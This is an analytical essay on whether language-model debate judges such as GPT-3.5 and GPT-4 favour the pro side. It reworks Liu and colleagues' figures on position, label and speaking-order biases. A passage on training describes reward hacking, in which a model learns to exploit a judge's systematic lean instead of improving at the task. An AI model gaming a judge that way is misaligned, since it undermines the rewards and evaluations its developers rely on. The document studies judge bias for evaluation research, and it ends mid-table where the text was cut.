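# Pro-side bias in language model judges, and whether it resembles human confirmation bias

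## How a language model judges a debate, and what counts as a side bias

A language model judge is a language model used to score texts or to decide which of two is better. Developers use such judges to grade chatbots' answers, supply rewards for training other models, and decide debates. In a debate, the pro side supports a motion, such as "Zoos should be closed", and the con side opposes it. A judge has a pro-side bias if it awards wins to the pro side more often than the debates warrant.

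The dispute is about why a judge would still lean towards the pro side after researchers have shuffled the names of the two sides and the order in which the instructions list them. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) suggested an explanation something like human confirmation bias, which is roughly the habit of handling evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The simpler competing explanations are real differences between the sides that shuffling doesn't remove, a tendency to agree with whatever a text asserts, the model's existing leaning on the motion, and side effects of training.

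### Why anyone lets a model judge

Researchers first turned to language models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and most open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, describes two advantages of using a model. The model can grade far more answers than a panel of people could, and it can write an explanation with each grade.

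The most common use of judge models is still to score other models. Anthropic, for example, has used a toolbox called Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

In training, the judge's score becomes the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a common arrangement for fields such as medicine, where answers can't be checked automatically. The judge marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the training algorithm pushes the model towards answers with higher marks. A flaw in the judge matters more here than when the judge is only used to rank models, because it can lead to reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model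 in training learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors instead of getting better at the task. Random errors mostly cancel out over many examples, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent lean towards one kind of answer.

Debate between AIs began as a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. A person who could not have found the answer may still be able to see which side's argument fails. Irving and colleagues intended the judge to be human, with trained models as substitutes when human time was short. Language models are now often the judges. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one player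 proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticises it, and a weaker model votes eight times on the exchange. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. A judge biased towards one role would add to that role's reward in every round, whatever the players wrote.

### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes any such judgment as a function of two inputs: the material to evaluate and its context, which is usually a template of instructions. The output may be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two options, or a selection from a longer list. Some templates allow a tie.

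Debate templates vary a good deal. The one in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) gives the topic, the whole script and criteria such as clarity, factuality and rebuttal, then asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each side and an overall winner. Liu and colleagues used a much simpler template, which gives the judge the full text of the debate, with a label before each speech to identify the speaker, and asks it to reply with only the winner's label.

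Their template has slots for the speeches and the labels but none for the motion. Unless a speaker quotes the motion, the model has to work out from the speeches what the two sides are arguing about and who is on which side.

### One debate, five properties

Suppose Ana and Ben debate the motion "Zoos should be closed". Ana opens by arguing that confinement makes large animals ill and that visitors learn little from watching them. Ben answers that zoos bred the Arabian oryx back from extinction in the wild. Ana replies that a breeding centre needs no visitors. Ben closes by saying that the centre needs the visitors' ticket money. The transcript labels Ana's speeches "A" and Ben's "B", and the judge's instructions end with a request to answer either A or B.

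If the judge answers "A", Ana has won, but the verdict alone doesn't show why, because she differs from Ben in five ways.

| Property | Ana | Ben | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Pro | Con | Reword the motion as "Zoos should stay open" |
| Label | A | B | Swap the two letters throughout |
| Place in the instructions | First | Second | Ask for "either B or A" |
| Speaking order | Opens | Closes | Hold a new debate |
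| Arguments | Animal welfare | Breeding and its funding | Rewrite the speeches |

Only the arguments should affect the judge's decision. Biases based on three of the other properties have their own names. Position bias is a preference for an option because it comes first or second in the judge's instructions. Label bias is a preference for an option because of its name, such as "B" over "A". Last-speaker bias is a preference for the side that speaks last in the debate.

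The literature's terms for these biases are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues call label bias "lexical bias" and last-speaker bias "order bias". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *position* bias as favouring a response for its order rather than its quality, where "order" means place in the prompt, not who spoke last.

A script can easily change the debaters' labels and positions without altering the speeches. Zheng and colleagues reran their comparisons with the assistants renamed to see whether a judge was reacting to the position or the name. They also suggested two ways to cancel position bias. One is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if both answers agree. The other is to assign positions at random, so that the bias averages out over many comparisons.

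Speaking order is harder to control for, because Ben's closing line makes sense only as a reply to Ana and can't be moved to the front without changing the debate. Irving and colleagues foresaw this asymmetry and proposed, among other remedies, that both agents speak simultaneously in each round, or that they hold two debates and each go first in one. Researchers working with archived human debates can do neither, so they can only choose which debates to include.

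Unlike a side's label or place, its stance depends on how the motion is worded. If the motion had read "Zoos should stay open", Ben would have been the pro side without changing a word. But stance is also tied to content, because whoever supports closing zoos will use the arguments for closing them. Shuffling labels and places does not separate stance from those arguments.

### What a verdict is measured against

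Researchers need a standard for calling a verdict wrong, and Liu and colleagues used audience votes on debates from the website debate.org. Users there voted on which side made the more convincing arguments. The researchers counted a side as the winner if it led by more than two votes, and they excluded debates with a forfeit. These votes measure how persuasive each side was to the people who voted. Those people may have had leanings too, so a bias measured this way is strictly a gap between the model and that audience.

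Other experiments use questions with known right answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue over reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could not see. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one debater a true statement about a little-known topic in science or technology and the other a false one. A known answer is a firmer standard, but it tests whether the judge picked the true side, which is different from whether the judge picked the side that argued better. The debater defending the truth can argue worse and deserve to lose, and a motion like the one about zoos has no known right answer to check against.

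Another option is to compare verdicts with chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compares the second speaker's wins in sequential debates with the distribution expected from 290 fair coin tosses. Even for speaking order, this assumes that hearing the opponent first gives no real advantage, since a judge that rewards a better-informed reply is judging correctly.

A 50/50 split between pro and con verdicts is a poor standard for detecting stance bias, because people don't write motions to make both sides equally easy to defend. If a set contains many motions that most informed people would accept, a perfect judge will rule for the pro side most of the time. A result of 60 pro verdicts in 100 is therefore as consistent with the choice of motions as with bias. Khan and colleagues had a related problem when ranking debaters, because some answers are easier to argue for than others.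 They had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the results, which makes the ranking fair to the debaters but doesn't remove the easier answer's advantage.

More data of the same kind will not show whether a judge favors the pro side or pro sides argue better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds that a judge prefers text *a* to text *b* as the difference in their quality, plus *c* times the difference in some feature that may sway the judge, plus a constant for position. The paper considers features such as elaborate wording, but the same reasoning applies to stance. If the feature is 1 for a pro side and 0 for a con side, *c* is the judge's bias toward pro. Raising the quality of every pro side by some amount and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so the two explanations fit the data equally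 well. Position does not have this problem, because a researcher can show the same pair in both orders. Separating stance from quality requires either trusted labels from outside or a design in which the same content appears under both stances.

### Putting a number on it

A convenient source of outside labels is a balanced set, a sample of debates in which each side wins equally often and speaks last equally often. Liu and colleagues built theirs from four groups of equal size: pro opens and wins, pro opens and loses, con opens and wins, con opens and loses. Each group held 125 three-round debates, 125 four-round debates and 75 five-round debates, for a total of 1,300 across the four groups. In the archive they drew on, con had won 63.1% of the three-round debates and had spoken last in about 78% of them, so without balancing, a judge that favored the last speaker would have appeared to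 favor con.

On a balanced set, a judge that agreed with every label would give pro exactly half the wins. Two kinds of error move it away from half. Let *f* be the share of con-won debates that the judge gives to pro, and *m* the share of pro-won debates that it gives to con. Pro then collects 1 − *m* of one half of the set and *f* of the other half:

share of pro verdicts = (1 − *m*)/2 + *f*/2 = 1/2 + (*f* − *m*)/2

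The pro-side bias is the difference from one half, (*f* − *m*)/2, and a negative value means a bias towards con. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula for any judge with two possible verdicts. If pro truly won a share *t* of the debates, the judge will on average give pro the win in a share *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f* of them. When *t* is one half, this share equals one half plus the pro-side bias.

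In a hypothetical set of 200 debates, each side wins 100. A judge gives pro 24 of the debates that con won and gives con 8 of the debates that pro won, so *f* = 0.24 and *m* = 0.08. Pro receives 92 + 24 = 116 verdicts, or 58%, and the bias is 0.08. This bias is a little over three standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The same judge is right in 168 debates out of 200, which is 84%. Accuracy on a balanced set equals 1 − (*f* + *m*)/2. It depends on the sum of the two error rates, while the bias depends on their difference, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. A second judge with 16 errors in each direction would also score 84% but have no bias. A third, with 40 errors in each direction, would also be unbiased, but at 60% accuracy it would not be much use. Accuracy does limit how large the bias can be. A judge that is right 84% of the time cannot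 have a bias above 0.16, and it would reach that only if all its errors favoured the same side.

This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers publish diagnostics of the judge's quality alongside its raw scores. The direction of the errors can also matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider a judge whose verdicts serve as rewards for a model that proposes answers. Endorsing a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a deserved reward. If the proposer corresponds to the pro side, *f* is the more harmful error.

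An unbalanced sample can hide the bias. If the first judge, with its *f* of 0.24 and *m* of 0.08, judged a sample in which con won 63.1% of the debates, as in the three-round archive, it would give pro 0.369 × 0.92 + 0.631 × 0.24, or about 49%, of the verdicts. That split looks nearly even, but a judge that always agreed with the voters would give pro 37%.

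## The pro-side preference found in GPT-3.5, and its reverse in GPT-4

Liu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from November 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI has since replaced both, and the researchers warned that later versions might not share the biases they found. They suggested confirmation bias because GPT-3.5 leaned towards pro after the shuffling, but GPT-4 leaned towards con in the same test. The paper's tables support the GPT-3.5 result much better than the GPT-4 one.

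### The debates and the voters

The debates come from a public collection of 77,655 held on debate.org, where two users argued a motion in writing, with one speech each per round. Debates in the collection average about 1,575 words. Liu and colleagues kept only those with three to five rounds. Visitors voted on arguments, conduct, sources, and spelling and grammar, but the researchers used only the votes on arguments. Three-round debates drew about ten votes and longer ones about seven, with an average margin of roughly five. The "correct" winner is therefore the side that a small group of visitors preferred, usually by a fairly wide margin.

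The researchers drew two samples and measured bias mainly on the balanced one. The other had 1,500 debates, 500 of each length, and kept the archive's natural proportions. In that sample, Con won most debates of every length, though its lead was smaller in four-round debates, where it won 55.1%.

On the second sample, GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters in 82.0% of debates at its best, and GPT-4 in 86.2%. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates by hand and matched the voters in 77.3% and 78.7% of them. Both models did better on the same debates, with GPT-3.5 scoring 79.7% and GPT-4 84.0%. A third model, Llama 2 70B, scored 65.7%, slightly worse than always naming the last speaker as the winner, so the researchers left it out of the bias experiments.

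The experiments used several pairs of labels for the two sides: A/B, P/C, 1/−1 and Pro/Con. The pro side's label is written first, so "B/A" means the pro side is B. The choice of labels affected accuracy, and GPT-3.5's fell to 72.1% when 1/−1 replaced A/B.

GPT-3.5 did far worse when the instructions asked for the loser instead of the winner. A judge that has compared the arguments should do about equally well at both tasks. GPT-4 nearly did, scoring 80.9% when asked for the loser, but GPT-3.5 dropped to 37.7%. Its weighted F1 score, which falls when a judge neglects one of the two possible answers, was 24.7 out of 100. These scores are consistent with a judge that gave the same answer to almost every debate, so GPT-3.5's one-letter verdicts may not reflect opinions about the motion.

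### Position, label and the last word

Both models favoured whichever option the instructions listed second. To measure this, the researchers listed the pro side's label first in every prompt, then shuffled the positions. Under A/B labels, shuffling changed GPT-3.5's verdict from con to pro in 86 of the balanced debates and from pro to con in 25. For GPT-4, the numbers were 54 and 6.

Liu and colleagues next swapped the labels while keeping the positions shuffled. When pro's label changed from A to B, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in favour of pro in 178 debates and against pro in 59. GPT-4 also preferred B, by 36 changes to 4. Both models preferred "−1" to "1" more strongly, by 556 changes to 33 for GPT-3.5 and 166 to 11 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 showed almost no preference between M and N. They concluded that the preference for B comes from how people conventionally use A and B, since M and N are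 also neighbours in the alphabet but rarely stand for a sequence.

GPT-4's reaction to the labels "Pro" and "Con" was the most extreme. In 581 debates it ruled against the pro side when the transcript called that side "Pro", and for it when the transcript called it "Con". The reverse happened in only 6 debates. The researchers point out that swapping the labels may confuse the judge, because the speeches reveal which side each speaker is really on. But if GPT-4 had ignored the swapped labels and named the winner by its actual stance, many pro wins would also have become con wins. Almost none did, so GPT-4 probably had some preference for the word "Con" itself.

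On the balanced set, a judge with no last-speaker bias would pick the pro side 50% of the time, whichever side spoke last. The researchers always listed the pro side's label first in this test.

| Judge, with A/B labels | Pro verdicts when pro spoke last | Pro verdicts when con spoke last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 389 of 642 (61%) | 215 of 642 (33%) | 27 points |
| GPT-4 | 359 of 650 (55%) | 293 of 649 (45%) | 10 points |

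Like these two models, the model judge in the sequential debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* preferred the last word, favouring the second debater whichever models were debating. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges favoured the first speaker.

### The double shuffle

Each of these biases can look like a preference for a stance. If con is always labelled B, always second in the instructions and usually last to speak, a judge with these biases will favour con even if it has no preference for either stance. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to cancel all three biases at once.

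They started from the balanced set, in which each side spoke last equally often. For every debate, they gave each side a 50% chance of being labelled A and shuffled the order in which the instructions named the labels. The judge may still prefer the label B, the option named second and the side that spoke last, and those preferences still cause mistakes. But these mistakes now favor pro about as often as con, so any lean towards one stance must come from something else.

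The researchers ran this test on both models with A/B labels and with 1/−1 labels. They report that GPT-3.5 leaned towards the pro side and GPT-4 towards the con side. They present the results in four confusion matrices, grids that compare the voters' winner with the judge's. In discussing the matrices, they don't state the size of either lean or report a significance test.

The paper's other tables allow an estimate that Liu and colleagues did not make. With A/B labels and pro always listed first, GPT-3.5 gave pro 389 + 215 = 604 of 1,284 verdicts. Shuffling the positions moved 86 debates to pro and 25 to con, raising pro's total to 665. Swapping the letters then moved 178 to pro and 59 to con, raising it to 784. Random assignment of the letters should put pro's total about halfway between 665 and 784, or roughly 56% of the verdicts. The table repeats this calculation for all four combinations.

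| Judge and labels | Pro verdicts, pro always listed first | Positions shuffled | Positions shuffled, labels swapped | Estimated pro share in a double shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, A/B | 604 | 665 | 784 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, 1/−1 | 308 | 394 | 917 | 51% |
| GPT-4, A/B | 652 | 700 | 732 | 55% |
| GPT-4, 1/−1 | 524 | 554 | 709 | 49% |

For GPT-3.5 with A/B labels, the estimate agrees with the published result. The lean is six points on nearly 1,300 debates, about five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1/−1 labels, the estimated lean is under one point, too small to distinguish from zero. A general preference for the pro side should not depend this much on the labels.

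The GPT-4 estimate with A/B labels is harder to reconcile with the paper, because it leans five points towards pro, while the confusion matrix is supposed to show a lean towards con. With 1/−1 labels the estimate does lean towards con, but only by about a point.

A smaller experiment in the same paper also points towards pro. The researchers repeated some of their tests on IQ2, a set of 108 much longer debates averaging 17,579 words. Most were too long for GPT-3.5, so only GPT-4 took part. Balancing by winner and last speaker left 52 debates, 13 of each kind. With A/B labels, the researchers tried every combination of label and position:

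| Pro side's label | Side listed second | Con verdicts out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Con | 49 |
| A | Pro | 18 |
| B | Con | 18 |
| B | Pro | 2 |

The speeches are identical in all four rows, yet con's share of the verdicts ranges from 4% to 94%. On debates of this length, GPT-4's verdicts depended largely on label and position. Since the four rows cover each label and each position equally, their average should approximate the result of a double shuffle. Con gets 87 of the 208 verdicts and pro gets 121, or 58%. Liu and colleagues used the IQ2 results to confirm the position, label and last-speaker biases, and did not calculate this average. The sample is only 52 debates, but the lean toward pro is again the opposite of the one they report for GPT-4.

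The estimates assume that the different tables describe the same runs, and the tables contain mistakes. One row counts 674 balanced debates in which con spoke last, though there were only 650; two of its cells were probably swapped. Another row adds up to 1,552 verdicts on a sample of 1,500. In the table of GPT-4's last-speaker results, two rows are labeled 1/−1, and the second is almost certainly Pro/Con. (The estimate above uses the first.) So the error could be in a table or in the matrix. Liu and colleagues call GPT-4's stance bias "less evident" than GPT-3.5's. Given the conflicting numbers, the con lean in GPT-4 is too uncertain to base an explanation on. GPT-4 may not lean toward con at all, so an account of GPT-3.5's pro lean does not have to explain a reversal in the stronger model.

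### Asking for reasons first

In a pilot with GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues instructed the judge to explain its evaluation before naming a winner. Earlier work had reported that this weakens position bias. They kept A/B labels and always listed pro first. If the explanation had only removed the preference for the second option, pro's share of wins should have risen to about its level with shuffled positions, but it rose further. They thought it likely that writing the explanation had introduced a new bias towards pro, and left the question for later experiments.

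The pilot result has a simpler explanation. In the comparison run with shuffled positions, pro was still always labeled A, and GPT-3.5 preferred B, so that run was still biased against pro. If writing an explanation weakened both the position bias and the label bias, pro's share would rise above the comparison run without any new bias. By the estimate above, removing both would raise it from about 52% to 56%. This matters for the comparison with confirmation bias, because a judge that argued itself into agreeing with the motion would look more like a biased human reasoner than one that only outputs a letter.

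The new instructions also told the judge to avoid bias and ignore the order of the responses, so even a clear rise in pro verdicts could have come from that warning instead of the explanation. A better pilot would have combined the request for an explanation with the double shuffle and added the warning separately.

### Did the judge know what the topic was?

Liu and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 might be "favoring agreement with the debate topic". This is hard to establish because their template leaves out the motion. Under A/B or 1/−1 labels, the judge had to work out from the speeches which side was pro.

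It is sometimes hard to tell which debater is on the pro side. The paper prints one debate in full, about whether morality is possible without God. The opening speaker argues that an atheistic world view cannot account for morality, and the opponent argues that it can. The opening speaker is pro, but someone reading only the speeches might well think the opponent is, since the opponent defends the positive claim. The clearest clue comes in the third round, when the opening speaker writes "(con)" after the opponent's username.

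A judge that simply tends to agree with positive claims would probably favour con in this debate. To favour pro because it agreed with the motion, it would first have to infer the motion's wording. GPT-3.5 may have done this in many debates, since debaters often quote or paraphrase the motion, but nobody has checked how often they do so in this sample, or whether the pro lean is larger when they do. Without that check, the experiment can show only a lean towards pro speeches, which might come from agreement with the motion or from anything else that pro speeches tend to have in common.

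The Pro/Con labels offer a rough test of whether agreement with the topic caused the lean. They tell the judge who supports the motion, so they should help the pro side if it did. On the sample with natural proportions and shuffled positions, GPT-3.5 gave pro 590 of 1,494 verdicts under Pro/Con labels and 610 of 1,491 under A/B, so labeling the stances gave pro no visible advantage. However, GPT-3.5 may also have been biased toward the label "Con", as GPT-4 apparently was, which could have hidden a modest effect. The A/B labels had their own bias against pro, so neither condition is an unbiased baseline.

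Later experiments can avoid this problem. The judge's instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, for instance, include the topic and both debaters' stances. Rerunning the debate.org experiment with and without a line giving the motion would test the agreement explanation much more directly than the original did.

### The lean in natural proportions

In the sample of 1,500 debates, with positions shuffled, GPT-3.5 gave pro 610 of 1,492 verdicts when pro was A and 755 of 1,489 when pro was B, for an average share of 45.8%. In the archive's proportions, the voters gave pro 39.9% of the wins. GPT-3.5 therefore appears to have favored pro by about six points more than the voters did.

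Over half of that gap needs no bias to explain it. Con won more debates, so there were more con wins for the judge to get wrong. Suppose an even-handed judge matches the voters in 82% of debates and errs at the same rate whichever side won. Its expected share of pro verdicts is

0.399 × 0.82 + 0.601 × 0.18 ≈ 43.5%.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, leaves only 2.3 points for a pro-side bias, about two standard errors from zero. It relies on GPT-3.5's 82% accuracy under A/B labels, because the paper gives no figure for B/A. If accuracy averaged over the two runs was only 71%, the estimated bias would be zero.

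Con usually spoke last in the archive, and GPT-3.5 favoured the last speaker. That should have pushed its verdicts towards con, so the remaining 2.3 points may understate its lean towards pro. The natural sample is compatible with the six-point lean estimated from the balanced one, but is not convincing by itself. With 1/−1 labels the corresponding average is 42.9%, slightly below what the even-handed judge would give, which again suggests that the lean depended on the choice of labels.

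### Has anyone tried newer models?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the double shuffle on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several later papers report related tests, but these don't show whether newer models favor one side. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests how well models judge debate speeches, but has them score one speech at a time instead of choosing between two sides. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which describes a system that stages debates to detect misinformation, changes the speaking order and the side labels on 200 news items, half of them fake. It records the absolute difference in the judge's scores, which shows how far a score moved but not which side gained.

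Newer models do lean towards pro in some tasks other than judging. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, put neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious issues to leading models. Every model they tested in full took the pro position more often than the con, in one case 78.8% of the time. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examines what models write when asked to argue for one side. The models hedged more when arguing for con, and refusals on the con side outnumbered those on the pro side by 2.86 to 1. Neither result shows how the same models would judge a debate between two other people, because a model can hold an opinion, or be reluctant to argue for the opposite one, and still recognise the better argument.

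In the closest thing to a later judging result, a jury of AI judges favored the opposition, giving it 71.7% of the wins. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They balanced which models proposed and which opposed, and the debaters wrote each round's speeches without seeing what the other was writing in that round, so neither could answer the other's final speech.

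That lean is much larger than any in the double shuffle, but it may not be a bias. Prasad and Nguyen were studying the debaters' overconfidence, and they had no audience votes to show who deserved to win. The opposition may have argued better. With only six motions, two or three that were easier to attack than to defend would also be enough to produce the lean, even though the researchers had rewritten the motions to give both sides a clear burden of proof. Rerunning the debates with each motion reversed would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

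## Differences between the two sides that shuffling leaves in place

Shuffling doesn't change the speeches. If people argue for motions differently from how they argue against them, GPT-3.5 might have preferred something about how the pro speeches were written. That would explain its six-point lean toward the pro side without appealing to agreement or belief.

A difference between the two sides distorts the measurement only if the judge weighs it differently than the voters did. If the pro speeches in a balanced set contain more statistics, for example, the verdicts should still split about evenly when the judge values statistics as much as the voters did, and shift towards pro only when it values them more.

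### How pro and con speeches differ

On debate.org, pro usually speaks first, and the first speaker is often the person who proposed the debate. In the debate about God and morality that Liu and colleagues print in full, the first speaker thanks "whoever accepts this challenge". A challenger can pick a familiar motion and word it favourably, which should help pro, but the challenger's opponent usually speaks last.

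Speaking last seems to matter more. Voters chose the last speaker as the winner in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Con spoke last in about 78% of debates and won about 60% of the mixed sample. If con also won 60% of all 6,058 debates, it won about 68% of the debates it closed, and pro won about 67% of those it closed. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, con led in the archive almost entirely because it spoke last more often. If con instead won 63.1% of all the debates, its rate in three-round debates, the figures become 70% for con and 60% for pro, which would leave con with some advantage beyond speaking last more often.

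A balanced set mostly removes this difference, since each side opens half the debates. But balancing can't make the motions alike. Someone who plans to attack a motion probably words it differently from someone who plans to defend it.

The burden of proof is harder to balance. By a common convention, the pro side has to establish the motion, so con wins if neither side is convincing. Voters who follow this convention will give con some debates that pro argued slightly better. Liu and colleagues' template doesn't mention a burden of proof, so a judge that only compares the speeches may give those debates to pro. Balancing the number of pro and con wins doesn't fix this, because those debates still count as con wins. In preliminary experiments, the researchers added a definition of winning to the prompt and saw no significant change in performance. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because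 accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one side to the other. Of the content differences, this one seems to me the most likely source of a pro lean.

Prasad and Nguyen's jury favoured the opposition even though both sides had a burden of proof. It consisted of two copies each of three models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Before choosing the three models, the researchers tested candidate judges on six sample debates. Some consistently favoured the proposition and others the opposition. The candidates all read the same speeches, so the speeches alone can't explain why they leaned in opposite directions, although six debates is a very small sample.

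Pro also tends to build a case while con attacks it, so a judge that gives more weight to rebuttal would lean towards con, and one that gives more weight to a positive case would lean towards pro. Voters on debate.org seem to have given rebuttal little weight. In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019), a measure of how debaters take up each other's points predicted the winner in 58.7% of cases, while always guessing the more common result scored 57.2%. A model judge that gives rebuttal more weight than these voters did would lean towards con even on a balanced set, so this would not explain GPT-3.5's lean towards pro.

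When models debate, their beliefs can change their speeches. In the sequential debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a model judge rated arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the debater's beliefs. It rated arguments that matched those beliefs as more defensive in about 54% of comparisons. Better ratings don't necessarily help a side, since the paper's main finding is that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

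Differences in length could favour either side, depending on which writes more. In the same 2019 corpus, length predicted the winner in 58.5% of 1,635 debates, barely better than guessing. Language models may be more sensitive to length. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They found biases related to length and position that better prompting only partly reduced. A balanced set equalises wins and closing speeches, but researchers would have to match debates separately on word count and amount of evidence.

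Finally, many motions propose a change, so pro often argues for reform and con for leaving things alone. There are plenty of exceptions, such as "Preserve Net Neutrality", or "Preschool is a waste of time", where pro does the attacking. If most motions in a sample lean to one side politically, a judge with the same politics would favour pro, and balancing would remove this only if the voters shared those politics. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis on parliamentary debating, found signs of political bias in human judges, both in tournament results and in a survey.

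### What the voters bring with them

If debates are balanced on audience votes, the standard includes the audience's preferences. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, measured how much those preferences matter on debate.org. They collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes, and used the voters' profiles to predict which debater each voter would favour.

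One test used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and counted only voters who described themselves as one or the other. On political topics, knowing which debater shared the voter's ideology predicted the vote 80.4% of the time. Features of the language predicted it 59.6% of the time, and always guessing the more common result was right 50.9% of the time. The comparison puts the language features at a little disadvantage, because a model that sees only the text has to predict the same vote for everyone in a debate, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 75.4%. The test also used each voter's total points, not just the vote on arguments.

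Beliefs mattered less among voters who changed their minds. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict which debater had persuaded each of these voters in debates on religion. Predictions based on matching religious views were right 65.4% of the time, as were predictions based on the best language features.

The effects of voters' strong beliefs on the two sides cancel if voters agree with about as many motions as they reject. But suppose they reject more, and con wins 60 of every 100 debates when each side deserved 50, so that ten of con's wins should have gone to pro. On a balanced set, a fair judge would then give pro one in six of the debates that the voters gave con, and would appear to have a pro-side bias of about eight points.

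The real effect is probably smaller, because most of con's lead seems to come from speaking last, which the balanced set already corrects for. If con won 60% of the archive, almost none of its lead is left for the voters' beliefs to explain. If it won 63.1%, the remaining lead could make a fair judge look biased by up to about five points. Voters who undervalue pro could explain some of GPT-3.5's lean toward pro, but they could explain all of it only if pro sides deserved to win more than half the time.

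The rule for declaring a winner can have a similar effect. Intelligence Squared, the series of public debates behind the IQ2 set, polls its audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. This puts a side that starts out popular at a disadvantage, because it has fewer people left to convert. In *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 of these debates, the side supporting the motion started with at least 60% of the audience in seven debates and won only one of them.

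One of the 88 debates was about whether safe spaces are dangerous. The pro side won over 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while con won over 26% and 33%. Con was still the official winner, because pro had started with 57% of the audience and had more supporters to lose. The analysis found six debates in which the official winner converted smaller shares of both groups, and con was the winner in five of them. A judge that recognised the more persuasive side would have seemed to favour pro in those five. If the IQ2 labels follow the official results, this may have contributed to GPT-4's pro lean on that set.

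Formal debate competitions would also be a useful comparison, because their judges have training and explicit criteria. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have compiled twelve years of results from one American college debate format to test for side bias overall and by topic.

### People judging AI debates

When models write the debates, researchers can change one side's style without changing the evidence. The October 2026 experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did this with 369 human judges, who each read one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

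The researchers started from four ordinary debates, one per story, and rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways: making them longer, adding professional jargon, introducing fallacies, or having the debater keep returning to the facts from its opening speech. This produced 64 altered debates, split evenly between the two sides.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with added length the highest, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so ordinary differences in style may have a smaller effect. Still, human voters seem to respond to more than the evidence. If pro speakers on debate.org were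 wordier and voters rewarded them for it, a judge less influenced by length would appear to lean towards con.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Among the 72 people who judged the four unaltered debates, 75% chose correctly when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. The first speaker won 51 of the 72 verdicts. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so this compares two stories with two others. The stories also varied in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 72% among the judges who explained their verdicts. Four stories are too few to separate the advantage of speaking first from the strength of each case.

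The judges' beliefs can also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. On claims about COVID-19, debate improved on consultancy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views and by 4.7% among sceptics.

### When label and position effects don't cancel

The double shuffle cancels a preference for the label B only if that preference helps pro and con equally. The two sides still benefit equally if the preference is stronger when B comes second in the instructions, because pro and con are labeled B and listed second equally often. They benefit unequally if the label changes more verdicts in debates that con won than in debates that pro won.

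That could happen if one side's wins were closer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from the 2026 one, report more than 150,000 comparisons by 15 model judges, in which position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Similarly, a label might change the verdict only in close debates.

The table shows a hypothetical judge with no preference for either stance. It picks the better side when a debate is clear and the side labelled B when the debate is close. Each side won 100 debates, but 40 of con's wins were close, compared with only 20 of pro's.

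| Pro side's label | Pro verdicts in the 100 debates pro won | Pro verdicts in the 100 debates con won | Total out of 200 |
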